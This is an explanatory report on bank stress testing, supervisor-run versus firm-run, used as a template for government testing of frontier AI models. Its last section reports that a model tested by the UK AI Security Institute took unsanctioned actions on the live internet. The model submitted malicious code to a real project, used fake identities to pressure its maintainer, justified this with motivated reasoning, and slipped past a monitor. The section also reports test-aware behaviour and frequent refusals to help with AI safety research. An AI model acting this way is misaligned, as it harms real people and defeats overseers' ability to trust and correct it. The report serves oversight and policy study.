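# Supervisor-run and firm-run bank stress tests as a template for government testing of AI models

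## What is a bank stress test, and who can run it?

Government bodies in Britain and the United States now test some AI models before release, and so do the companies that develop them. Large banks have similarly faced both supervisors' stress tests and their own since 2009, so banking is a good place to look for evidence on how much it matters who does the testing.

A bank stress test is an estimate of what would happen to a bank's finances in a hypothetical severe recession. The tester picks a path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and markets, then estimates what the bank would lose and earn along that path and how much capital it would have left at the lowest point. The tester can be the bank, the public authority that supervises it, or a mix of the two.

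A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, equal to its assets minus its debts. It is not a reserve of cash. When borrowers default, the losses reduce capital first, and depositors and other creditors lose money only once the capital is gone.

The main ratio supervisors use to measure capital against risk is common equity tier 1 (CET1) divided by risk-weighted assets. CET1 is the highest-quality capital, roughly shareholders' equity. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. The US weights, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), are 0 percent for Treasury securities, 50 percent for most mortgages and 100 percent for most corporate loans. A hypothetical bank with $100 billion of each has risk-weighted assets of $150 billion. If it has $15 billion of CET1, its ratio is 10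 percent. If it then writes off $3 billion of corporate loans, with no income to offset the loss, CET1 falls to $12 billion, risk-weighted assets fall to $147 billion, and the ratio falls to about 8.2 percent.

### The steps of a stress test

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, included 32 banks in its 2026 stress test. The scenario was a deep recession in which unemployment rises to at least 10 percent and house prices, commercial property prices, share prices and interest rates all fall.

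The next step is to estimate the losses that scenario would cause. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), the 32 banks together lose $708 billion over nine quarters, including $625 billion on loans. Loss rates range from 1.5 percent on ordinary domestic mortgages to 17.1 percent on credit cards. Banks still collect interest and fees in a recession, and the Fed projects that this income will come to $719 billion after running costs. Losses and provisions for bad loans offset nearly all of it, leaving the banks with a combined pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion.

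The next output is the capital ratio for each quarter. The banks' combined CET1 ratio starts at 12.8 percent, falls to a low of 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter and recovers to 12.7 percent by the end. The low point matters most, because a bank that runs short of capital after a year may not survive until the recovery. Results vary widely between banks. First Citizens falls from 11.2 to 6.7 percent, while Bank of New York Mellon falls only from 11.9 to 11.8 percent.

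In the last step, the result has consequences for the bank. In a crisis, a bank whose capital falls too low in the test may have to raise new capital. In ordinary times, the Fed uses the result to help set how much capital the bank must hold from then on, and a bank that falls below its requirement faces limits on dividends and share buybacks.

### Who does what

The question of who runs a bank stress test has several answers. In *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime*, Schuermann (2016), a risk consultant and former official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, divided a stress test into three design choices: the scenario, the models, and the disclosure of results. Schuermann asked who should do the work for each one.

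Supervisors usually write one scenario for all banks so that they can compare results. But a scenario built around a fall in house prices barely affects a bank with few mortgages. Schuermann described one remedy, which is for each bank to design an additional scenario aimed at its own weak points. The Fed required banks to do this alongside its own scenario, as part of its review of their capital plans. In Europe, banks ran scenarios they had designed themselves in a separate exercise.

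Models turn a scenario such as 10 percent unemployment into a dollar figure for credit card losses. The supervisor can build its own models, accept the bank's, or use both. Schuermann found that US supervisors left banks fairly free to choose how they modelled, because the Fed could use its own models to check the banks' results for undue optimism. European supervisors fixed some of the assumptions that banks could use for losses and profits.

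The supervisor, the bank or both may publish the results. An authority can therefore write the scenario, leave the modelling to the banks and publish the results itself, which is roughly what the European Union does. Schuermann thought supervisors should publish a great deal in a crisis and less in calmer times, while banks should disclose generously at all times. There is a separate dispute over whether supervisors should also publish their models.

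The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" usually describe who does the modelling. In a top-down test, the public authority projects the results with its own models, while in a bottom-up test the bank uses its own. People also use the terms to describe how detailed the data are. In that usage, a top-down model works from broad totals, such as a bank's whole mortgage book, and a bottom-up model works from individual loans and adds them up.

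The Fed's test shows why the two meanings of "top-down" should be kept separate. It is top-down in the first sense because the supervisor runs it, but Hirtle and Lehnert (2014), in *Supervisory Stress Tests*, described the Fed as collecting much of its input loan by loan, with details of the borrower, the terms and the collateral. "Supervisor-run" and "firm-run" are therefore safer terms. The Fed estimates its models on data from many banks, so two banks with the same loans should get much the same projected losses, whatever either bank's own models imply. Banks still have a role in a supervisor-run test because they supply the data.

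### From the 2009 test to the Fed's own models

Stress testing predates the 2008 financial crisis. According to Hirtle and Lehnert, credit rating agencies used housing-slump scenarios in the late 1980s to judge savings banks and mortgage insurers. In 1992 Congress wrote a stress test into the capital rules for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored mortgage companies.

Stress tests became larger and more public in 2009. Investors did not believe the capital ratios that US banks were reporting. The Fed and the other federal bank regulators tested the 19 largest US-owned bank holding companies over a two-year horizon and published the results for each firm. Together, these companies held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

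The figures in that first test combined the banks' own projections with supervisors' models, historical benchmarks and supervisory judgement. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalled that supervisors reviewed the banks' data and modelling assumptions, and said this helped make the loss estimates believable. Barr, a Fed governor, was at the Treasury at the time, so this is an insider's account.

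Ten of the 19 firms had to raise capital, $75 billion in all. Nine did so without new government money. The tenth, GMAC (later Ally Financial), drew on a fund the Treasury had set up for the purpose. The regulators stated each shortfall in dollars rather than as a ratio, which Hirtle and Lehnert considered critical. A bank can improve its capital ratio by lending less, which shrinks the denominator, but it has to add capital to meet a dollar target.

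The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the test annual, and the Fed built its own models, in part to have estimates independent of the banks'. Until 2014, however, the Fed's published results combined its own loss models with the banks' projections of their balance sheets. A bank could still make itself look stronger by forecasting a smaller loan book in the recession, which would shrink the denominator of its capital ratio. Since 2014 the Fed has projected the balance sheets too, assuming that banks do not cut back the supply of credit.

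### Three regimes today

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all run regular tests of their large banks, and they divide the work differently.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the common scenario | The Fed | European authorities | The Bank of England |
| Who projects the results | The Fed, with its own models | Banks, under common rules; supervisors challenge the figures | Banks submit projections; the Bank of England adjusts them and settles the final figures |
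| Horizon | Nine quarters | Three years | Up to five years |
| How often | Every year for the largest banks | Every two years | Every two years |
| Use of the result | Sets a capital buffer by formula | Informs supervisors' judgement on extra capital | Informs supervisors' judgement on extra capital |

The EU's version is called "constrained bottom-up". The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the exercise, writes a long rulebook that limits what banks may assume, and national supervisors and the European Central Bank then question the results. The constraints have tightened so much that banks no longer run part of the test. A top-down model now supplies the fee income projections, and since the 2025 exercise the authorities have also centralised the projection of net interest income, the gap between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays on deposits and other funding.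 This is a large change because net interest income is most banks' main source of revenue. The EBA has drafted rules for the next exercise, in 2027.

The Bank of England falls between the other two, since it starts from what the banks submit but decides the final numbers itself. Schuermann noted that the Bank intended to focus its modelling on the financial system as a whole, meaning how trouble spreads between banks and into the economy, whereas the Fed appeared to concentrate on detailed results for each bank. The Bank also used its stress scenario to help set the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that supervisors can raise in good times and release in bad ones.

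### The stress capital buffer

The link from test to requirement is tightest in the United States. In the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020), the Board replaced a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets with a stress capital buffer, which it sets for each large bank from its own test results. The bank's own projections do not enter the formula, apart from the dividends it plans to pay:

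**Stress capital buffer = the larger of (a) 2.5% and (b) the fall in the CET1 ratio from its starting point to its projected low point, plus four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets.**

The buffer is added to a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5 percent, and the biggest banks also have a surcharge because their failure would do wider damage. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists Goldman Sachs with a buffer of 3.4 percent and a surcharge of 3.5 percent, for a total of 11.4 percent. Wells Fargo has a buffer at the 2.5 percent floor and a surcharge of 1.5 percent, for a total of 8.5 percent. UBS's American holding company has no surcharge but has a buffer of 5.2 percent.

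A hypothetical example shows why the choice of model matters. A bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 13 percent, and it plans a year of dividends that would lower the ratio by 0.5 percentage points. The Fed and the bank each run the same scenario.

| | Fed's model | Bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting CET1 ratio | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Projected low point | 9.5% | 11.0% |
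| Fall in the ratio | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Planned dividends | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Stress capital buffer | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Buffer in dollars | $40 billion | $25 billion |

The difference is $15 billion of capital for one bank, with the same scenario and the same loans. The calculation doesn't show which model is more accurate, and the bank might well be right. But the bank's number requires less capital, which gives the bank a reason to prefer it and is why a supervisor might hesitate to accept it. The floor limits the gap, because the buffer would still have been 2.5 percent if the bank's model had put the low point at 12 percent. In Britain or the EU, the same disagreement would not automatically change the bank's required capital by $15 billion, because supervisors there weigh the result before deciding how much extra capital to ask for.

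Starting with the 2028 cycle, the Fed will average results over two years when it calculates a bank's buffer, under a rule its board adopted by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). In the Fed's April 2025 proposal, the averaging applies to the fall in the ratio. If the invented bank's ratio had fallen by only 2.5 points in the previous year's test, the average fall would be 3.0 points and its buffer would be 3.5 percent instead of 4.0. Before the 2028 cycle, a single test counts, but the 2026 test will not be used. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep existing buffers in place until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that take account of public comments.

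## Why did supervisors build models of their own?

The Fed built its own models, at some cost, because it doubted that it could base a bank's capital requirement on the bank's estimate of its own losses. It could have continued checking the banks' projections instead, as European supervisors still do.

### Schuermann's case for two sets of models

Schuermann set out the case for supervisors' models in a February 2026 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, a research centre at the London School of Economics. He left the New York Fed in March 2011 as a senior vice president, after helping to lead its response to the 2008 crisis. He now heads the finance and risk practice at Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises banks and public bodies on stress testing. More testing could mean more work for his firm, although he also wants simpler models and less documentation, which would mean less work.

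Schuermann argues that a bank knows its own business better than any supervisor does, so its models should capture its own risks better. The supervisor's one advantage is that it has data from all the banks and can compare them. In his example, commercial property, a loss model that draws on many banks' loans is likely to be more robust than one that draws on a single bank's experience.

Pooling helps less when every bank in a country has had the same run of good years. Schaanning, chief risk officer of the Swiss financial firm Leonteq, pointed to Scandinavia in an essay in the same series for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026). Annual loan losses there peaked at roughly 6 to 7.5 percent of lending in the crises of the late 1980s and early 1990s, but in recent years most banks have lost a few tenths of a percent or less. A model built only on recent data may badly underestimate losses in a crisis,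 whether a bank or a supervisor builds it.

Schuermann also argued that incentives tend to make banks more optimistic than supervisors about how well they would withstand a shock. Banks would reply that supervisors are too pessimistic. He concluded that the most plausible outcome should lie between the bank's result and the supervisor's, and that the gap between them is informative. For instance, if a bank projects half the losses on office loans that its supervisor does, both have a reason to examine those loans.

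The range is a useful rule of thumb, but the true value may lie outside it. Both models could miss the same risk, particularly if they were fitted to data from the same calm period or start from the same scenario.

Schuermann therefore wants banks and supervisors to keep separate models and run their tests at the same time. Simultaneous tests make the results easier to compare and let the supervisor compare the scenarios that banks design for themselves. If many banks independently choose to test against a fall in office prices, the supervisor learns something about the whole system. At a minimum, he argues, a supervisor needs its own models to challenge the banks' figures.

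Leaving the main projections to banks does not necessarily save the supervisor work. The ABA Banking Journal (2023), an American banking trade publication, cited Bank for International Settlements estimates that the US test takes more than 40 full-time staff and the euro-area test over 300. Some of that gap is probably due to the different number of banks tested, but checking each bank's models also takes a lot of work.

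### The Fed's independence principle

The Fed went further than Schuermann's minimum. Its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) made independence a principle of the supervisor-run test. The Fed's models use detailed data from the banks but, as far as possible, not the banks' models or estimates. The Fed described its test as unique among regulators in this respect.

Supervisors built their own models mainly to treat banks equally, since one set of models covers every bank. The Board also wanted a view of the banks that it had formed without consulting them and that the public could use to judge them.

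The Fed's projections are not fully independent of the banks. To project trading losses, the Fed uses figures from the banks' internal models that show how much their positions would gain or lose when market prices move. It may also use a bank's estimate where it lacks the data to build a model. It monitors the quality of these estimates, for example by comparing them with benchmarks.

Twelve commenters responded to the proposal, and they disagreed about whether the Fed's models should be independent of the banks' models. Several wanted a test tailored to each bank, with more use of the bank's own models. One suggested that the Fed publish results from its own models but use the banks' models to judge their capital plans. Others strongly supported independence, and one recalled that banks' internal models had failed in the financial crisis.

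The Board kept the principle. It cited studies in which banks' models produced materially different loss estimates for the same portfolios, and reasoned that if it relied on those models, two banks with similar risks could get quite different capital results. It also argued that a common model can account for differences between banks, because a model with loan-level data can distinguish a risky portfolio from a safe one.

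Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, disputed that last point. Kupiec's *Stress testing and the representative bank model* used the same method to estimate one model on industry-wide data and others on individual banks' histories. Under the same stress scenario, the industry model's forecasts differed greatly from the bank-specific forecasts and from what happened to the banks. A common model treats banks consistently, but its forecasts can be repeatedly wrong for a bank whose customers behave unusually.

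### Did European banks adjust their models to look stronger?

Researchers can use the EU's constrained bottom-up test to check whether banks turn their modelling freedom to their own advantage. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compares the 2014 and 2016 tests. Niepmann and Stebunovs were both economists at the Federal Reserve Board, so they were assessing a rival to their own institution's approach.

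A bank's projected losses can change between tests for three reasons: a new scenario, new loans or a new model. The economists wanted to isolate the model. They could not see the banks' actual models, but the EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country and type of loan, along with the scenarios. From these they estimated an approximate model for each bank:

**log(loss rate ÷ (1 − loss rate)) = the bank's constant + the bank's sensitivity × the country's economic factor**

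The economic factor combines growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario. The logarithm keeps the predicted loss rate between 0 and 100 percent. Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated the equation separately for each test, so they could run one year's scenario and loans through the other year's model.

Suppose a bank holds the same loans in both 2014 and 2016. Its 2014 model projects losses of €4 billion under the 2014 scenario and €5 billion under the 2016 scenario, so the change of scenario raises projected losses by €1 billion. Its 2016 model projects losses of €4.2 billion under the 2016 scenario, so the change of model lowers them by €0.8 billion.

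Across 50 observations, the banks that the new scenario would have hurt most under their old models tended to be the ones whose model changes reduced losses most. In a summary of the work, *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated that total projected credit losses would have been about 28 percent higher if banks had kept their 2014 models.

The effect was small for the average bank, at 1.7 percent of its CET1 capital, but it averaged 15 percent for the ten banks that gained most. For a bank with a CET1 ratio of 12 percent, 15 percent of CET1 is about 1.8 percentage points of the ratio, which is a large difference in a stress test.

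Safer loans probably don't explain the pattern, which remained after Niepmann and Stebunovs adjusted for each bank's risk-weight density (its risk-weighted assets as a share of its total exposures). Investors also seemed to doubt that the loans had become safer. When the results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had cut projected losses more, but so did the cost of insuring against those banks' default. That makes sense if investors expected supervisors to require less capital, leaving more money for shareholders and less protection for creditors.

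Some of the changes could be ordinary correction rather than manipulation. The models predicted actual loan losses about as well overall as before, and perhaps slightly better. The banks whose 2014 models had most underpredicted losses tended to raise their projections. But correction does not obviously explain why the reductions were largest where the new scenario was harshest.

Kok, of the European Central Bank's stress test modelling division, raised further objections in *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*. The estimated equation leaves out each bank's starting default rate, which affects the path that follows. Supervisors had also challenged the banks' figures before publication, so the published figures are not purely the banks' work. Kok repeated the analysis with confidential data on 85 euro-area banks and found the same main result. Kok then used the banks' first submissions,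 made before any supervisory challenge, and judged that the main result still held, though it was statistically significant in only two of four versions.

The finding held up worst when Kok changed the economic variables in the equation. Kok counted only changes in the banks' sensitivity to the economy, reasoning that deliberate adjustment should show up there. A weak version of the effect remained when the equation included growth, unemployment and inflation, but with other sets of variables it disappeared or even reversed. Kok was sympathetic to the finding of strategic behaviour but doubted that the paper supported strong conclusions.

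That reading seems fair. The study gives good reason to suspect that some banks adjusted their models to suit the test, but the 28 percent figure depends on an approximation of models the economists never saw.

### Can scrutiny make up for it?

European supervisors deal with the problem by checking the banks' work closely. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks’ risk-taking* (Kok, Müller and Pancaro, 2019) describes how the European Central Bank does this. Over several months and three rounds, its staff compare each bank's projections with those from the central bank's own top-down models and with other banks' figures. They flag large differences, and the bank must either comply with the supervisor's view or explain the difference. If its explanation is still inadequate in the last round, it must comply.

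The three economists accepted that banks have room to understate their weaknesses, and asked whether the checking changed how banks behaved. They compared 63 banks in the 2016 test with 69 banks outside it, before and after the test. The tested banks' risk-weight density fell by about 4.2 percentage points relative to the others. Among tested banks with an above-median number of flags, density fell by 5.6 points more than among the rest.

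Supervisors chose the tested banks largely by size, so the difference between tested and untested banks could partly reflect size rather than scrutiny. Kok, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, gave average assets of €287 billion for the tested group and €8.8 billion for the other. The result held when they matched banks of more similar size. In the published version, Kok and colleagues (2023) also found that scrutiny worked only at banks with a strong risk management culture. If so, it may have the least effect at banks with a weak one, where supervisors most need it to work.

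The study also measured how risky banks' later business was, not how accurate their projections were. A bank could become safer after a test whose figures were too optimistic. Müller and Ongena, two of its authors, wrote in a World Bank blog post with the same title that the findings do not show how well the tests assess risk. They suggested that a top-down test might do that better if supervisors kept up their discussions with banks.

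Even in Europe, then, supervisors use their own models alongside the banks' models, because they need them to know which figures to question. The European evidence is relevant to how much weight the supervisor's model should have, but it gives little support to a test without one.

### When banks and the Fed disagree

American banks' own results can look more optimistic or more pessimistic than the Fed's, depending on the year and the measure. In 2026, 20 banks published results from their internal tests under the Fed's severe scenario. All 20 projected smaller loan losses than the Fed did, according to the Risk.net analysis *US banks more optimistic than Fed on loan losses*. JP Morgan's projection of $70.2 billion in loan losses differed most from the Fed's.

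In 2017 the banks projected larger losses than the Fed did. *Optimistic Fed?*, by Fox and Iyer, compares the results of 34 banks, which together projected pre-tax losses of $200.65 billion, against the Fed's $111.30 billion. Wells Fargo projected a loss of $17.1 billion, while the Fed projected a gain of $4.8 billion for the bank. Yet the banks also projected more capital relative to their risks. On average, their total capital ratio, a broader measure than the CET1 ratio, fell to a low of 14.8 percent in their own projections and 13.8 percent in the Fed's.

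These results can all fit together because they measure different things. Loan losses are only one part of pre-tax profit, which also depends on revenue and costs. The capital ratio depends on profit and on the size of the bank's risk-weighted assets. An invented bank with $130 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets shows how one set of projections can be more optimistic on loan losses, more pessimistic on profit and more optimistic on capital (ignoring tax and dividends):

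| | Fed's projection | Bank's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue after running costs | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| Loan losses | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| Pre-tax loss | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Remaining capital | $110 billion | $100 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets at the end | $1,000 billion | $870 billion |
| Capital ratio at the end | 11.0% | 11.5% |

Fox and Iyer named revenue assumptions as a possible cause of the 2017 profit gap. Shrinking balance sheets in the banks' own projections are a likely cause of the capital gap, though this is an inference. The Federal Reserve's projections maintain lending through the recession, whereas a bank's own may not. Some commenters on the Fed's 2019 statement asked it to let balance sheets shrink, which they said happens in practice.

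None of these gaps shows whose model is better. The imagined recession did not happen, so there is no outcome to compare with either projection. The Fed is also cautious by policy: when several assumptions are reasonable, it chooses the one that gives larger losses or lower revenue. A bank that projects smaller losses may be understating them, or it may not have added the same margin.

Analysts in 2017 were no better placed to judge. Cassidy, a bank analyst at RBC Capital Markets, told Fox and Iyer that the banks did not know what the Fed was using, and that analysts did not know what the banks were using. Breeden, who runs a stress-testing consultancy, doubted that either the banks or the Fed would be very good at projecting revenue, since both had far less practice at it than at projecting loan losses. The banks projected lower profits than the Fed did in 2017, which counts against a simple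 version of Schuermann's claim about optimism.

An independent model removes the bank's influence over the result, but supervisors may have biases too. Niepmann and Stebunovs described work by Bird and colleagues (2015), who found that the Fed appeared to push projected capital ratios up for large banks and down for poorly capitalised ones. In another essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), Aikman used the Bank of England's 2021 test to argue that supervisory tests tend to be optimistic, partly because the institutions that run them have an incentive to reassure.

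### The wrong scenario in 2023

A supervisor's model can also be used to test for the wrong risk. The Fed set capital requirements from its 2023 test using a single scenario, which was, as usual, a severe recession with falling interest rates. Schuermann pointed out that inflation was high at the time and central banks were raising rates steeply, a risk that was already visible when the Fed designed the scenario.

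Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed that spring. *Stressing the Stress Tests* (Sarin and Schuermann, 2025) attributes the failures to predictable rate rises by the Fed. Silicon Valley Bank held a large stock of long-dated bonds, which lose value when rates rise. In the Fed's scenario rates fell, which would have made a bank with those bonds look stronger. A second set of models would not have helped if it had used the same scenario.

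A scenario that moves interest rates in only one direction cannot test every bank. Schaanning cited a 2023 European Central Bank analysis of 102 banks. Net interest income would have fallen at 88 of them if rates fell and at the other 14 if rates rose. But measured by the economic value of their assets and liabilities, 76 banks stood to lose from rising rates and 26 from falling rates.

Sarin and Schuermann's remedy is to run three to five scenarios and average the capital losses from the two worst for the bank. If a bank's capital ratio fell by 1.5 percentage points in one scenario, 3 in another and 4 in a third, the result would be a fall of 3.5 points. A bank vulnerable to rising interest rates could no longer benefit from a test that considers only falling rates, and one extreme scenario would not determine its capital requirement by itself.

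More scenarios alone would not have caught Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, because the bank was not in the 2023 test and failed before the Fed published the results. Sarin and Schuermann also recommended testing more banks, testing whether they could keep their funding, and disclosing what all their securities would be worth at market value under stress. All of this takes staff and time, which Schuermann would free up by simplifying the models. He thought they had become so elaborate that they gave a false sense of precision about events too rare to model well.

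## How do government tests of AI models compare with developers' own?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually publish their own test results and their judgement of the risks. They take part in government tests voluntarily, and no formula turns a government's findings into a requirement the way the stress capital buffer turns a large American bank's stress test results into a capital requirement.

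### What happens before a release

Developers usually present their self-assessments in a system card, which describes a model and its test results, or in a longer risk report. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also describes how Anthropic monitors models inside the company, lists the limitations of the argument, and includes a review of the assessment by Anthropic's model Claude.

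Anthropic also sets the thresholds. In the same report, it explains changes to its thresholds for AI that automates AI research or helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. A bank has less control, even in a firm-run stress test, because the supervisor writes the common scenario and sets the minimum capital ratio.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is the main British tester. It has published work on hacking, chemical and biological risks, persuasion, safeguards against misuse, and whether models behave as intended. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI gets more access than the public. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI can, as a trusted tester, switch off the filters that normally block dangerous uses, so that it can see what a model can do without them.

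The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. A new director lost the job within days in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

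A separate American process tests models' hacking abilities. A June 2026 executive order told national security officials to create a classified way of measuring these abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that developers who take part give the government access to any model above a classified threshold for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline.

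AISI's access to new models has been less certain this year. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release. It dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph story covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

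### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 incident

The best example for comparing a public body's conclusions with a developer's began in July 2026, during a routine AISI test of hacking ability. AISI had seven models try to break into a simulated network, in 122 runs overall. In 10 of them, a model went beyond its task and took actions on the live internet that affected real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

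In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI accepted part of the blame because it had left internet access open, had no monitoring designed for the test, and had set up the task wrongly in some runs, which gave the model reason to think no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

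AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23 and agreed about how serious the behaviour was. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic's assessment was less optimistic than Schuermann would lead one to expect from a firm assessing itself, though AISI had already made the facts public by October.

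AISI's analysts concluded in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". The model often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave bad reasons for the claim. When the analysts replayed the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even when they included as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. But when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When explicitly told not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

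Anthropic had reached a similar view in September after assessing several incidents in its own hacking tests, in which it had told Claude models that they had no internet access when in fact they did. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that Anthropic, too, found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards concluding that its targets were simulated. Anthropic also reported that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the problem, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

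The two organisations differed over why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between better training and awareness of being tested as explanations. In its September assessment, Anthropic had tentatively credited training. AISI was more doubtful, on the basis of a larger evaluation in which it put eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks:

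| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

AISI could not tell how much of the fall from 60 percent to 0.3 percent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 was a real improvement, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. AISI also lacked information about how the developers had trained their models.

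Anthropic has that information, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer the more reassuring explanation. This resembles Schuermann's argument for having two sets of models. Here, the gap between the two accounts shows what an outsider would need to see to settle the question.

However, the October analyses were less separate than two independent stress tests, because AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement about Mythos 5 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if neither had seen the other's work, although Anthropic's findings from its own incidents support their conclusion. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for further review.

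### Tests of other models before release

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned activity by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Comparing a developer's successive models can show a trend that a single pass-or-fail result would not. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra's reasoning described its test environment as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its behaviour might differ in a real one. They still counted its attacks as violations because the task's instructions did not permit them even in a simulation.

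An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but it did find frequent refusals to help. Refusals are less alarming than sabotage, but a developer that relies on its models for safety research would still want to know about them.

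### How well does the bank template fit?

Each main part of a supervisor-run stress test has a rough counterpart in AI testing. The matches below are inferences, and some are stronger than others.

| Bank stress test | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recession scenario | Threat scenario, such as a model attacking outsiders to finish a task | There is little history to show which scenarios matter |
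| Supervisor's own model | Government's own tests | The government can test the actual product, but in artificial conditions |
| Portfolio data that banks must supply | Model access that developers grant | Developers can refuse |
| Comparison across banks | The same test on several developers' models | There is no common unit like the CET1 ratio |
| Capital buffer | Delayed release or added safeguards | No formula links the result to a consequence |

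The Fed can use past recessions to decide how far unemployment should rise in a scenario, but AI testers have much less history to draw on. In July, AISI set out to measure how well models could hack, but instead found out how they behaved when a task was hard. It admitted that it had not anticipated behaviour of that kind or severity. It turned the behaviour into a threat scenario and tested for it deliberately only afterwards. The Fed had less excuse in 2023, because the risk of rising interest rates was already visible.

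AI testers have one clear advantage over bank supervisors. AISI can run an AI model and watch what it does, whereas the Fed cannot put a bank through a recession and has to estimate the losses with a statistical model. It is uncertain whether the AI model would behave the same way outside the test.

A government's own tests may also depend on the industry, as the Fed's stress tests do when they use banks' figures for trading losses. AISI ran the simulations in its October evaluation using Opus 5, an Anthropic model that was also one of the eight being tested. There is no obvious sign that this favoured Anthropic, since another Anthropic model had the worst result, but a bank supervisor would probably want to check whether it did.

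The comparison with banks is weaker on access, because a large American bank must send the Fed its loan data, while Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. AISI did include Mythos 5.1 in its October evaluation, where the model did well, so in this case the lack of a requirement delayed the public test but did not prevent it. The delay still matters if the purpose of testing is to find problems before release. A voluntary system also lets a developer withhold the models it is most worried about, although nothing suggests that Anthropic did so here.

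A public tester adds most by comparing models across firms. A developer can test its own models in depth but may not have the same access to a rival's. For the October evaluation, AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and run both companies' models with their hacking filters off. AISI also compares downloadable models with leading developers' closed models. It found that recent downloadable models performed about as well on hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

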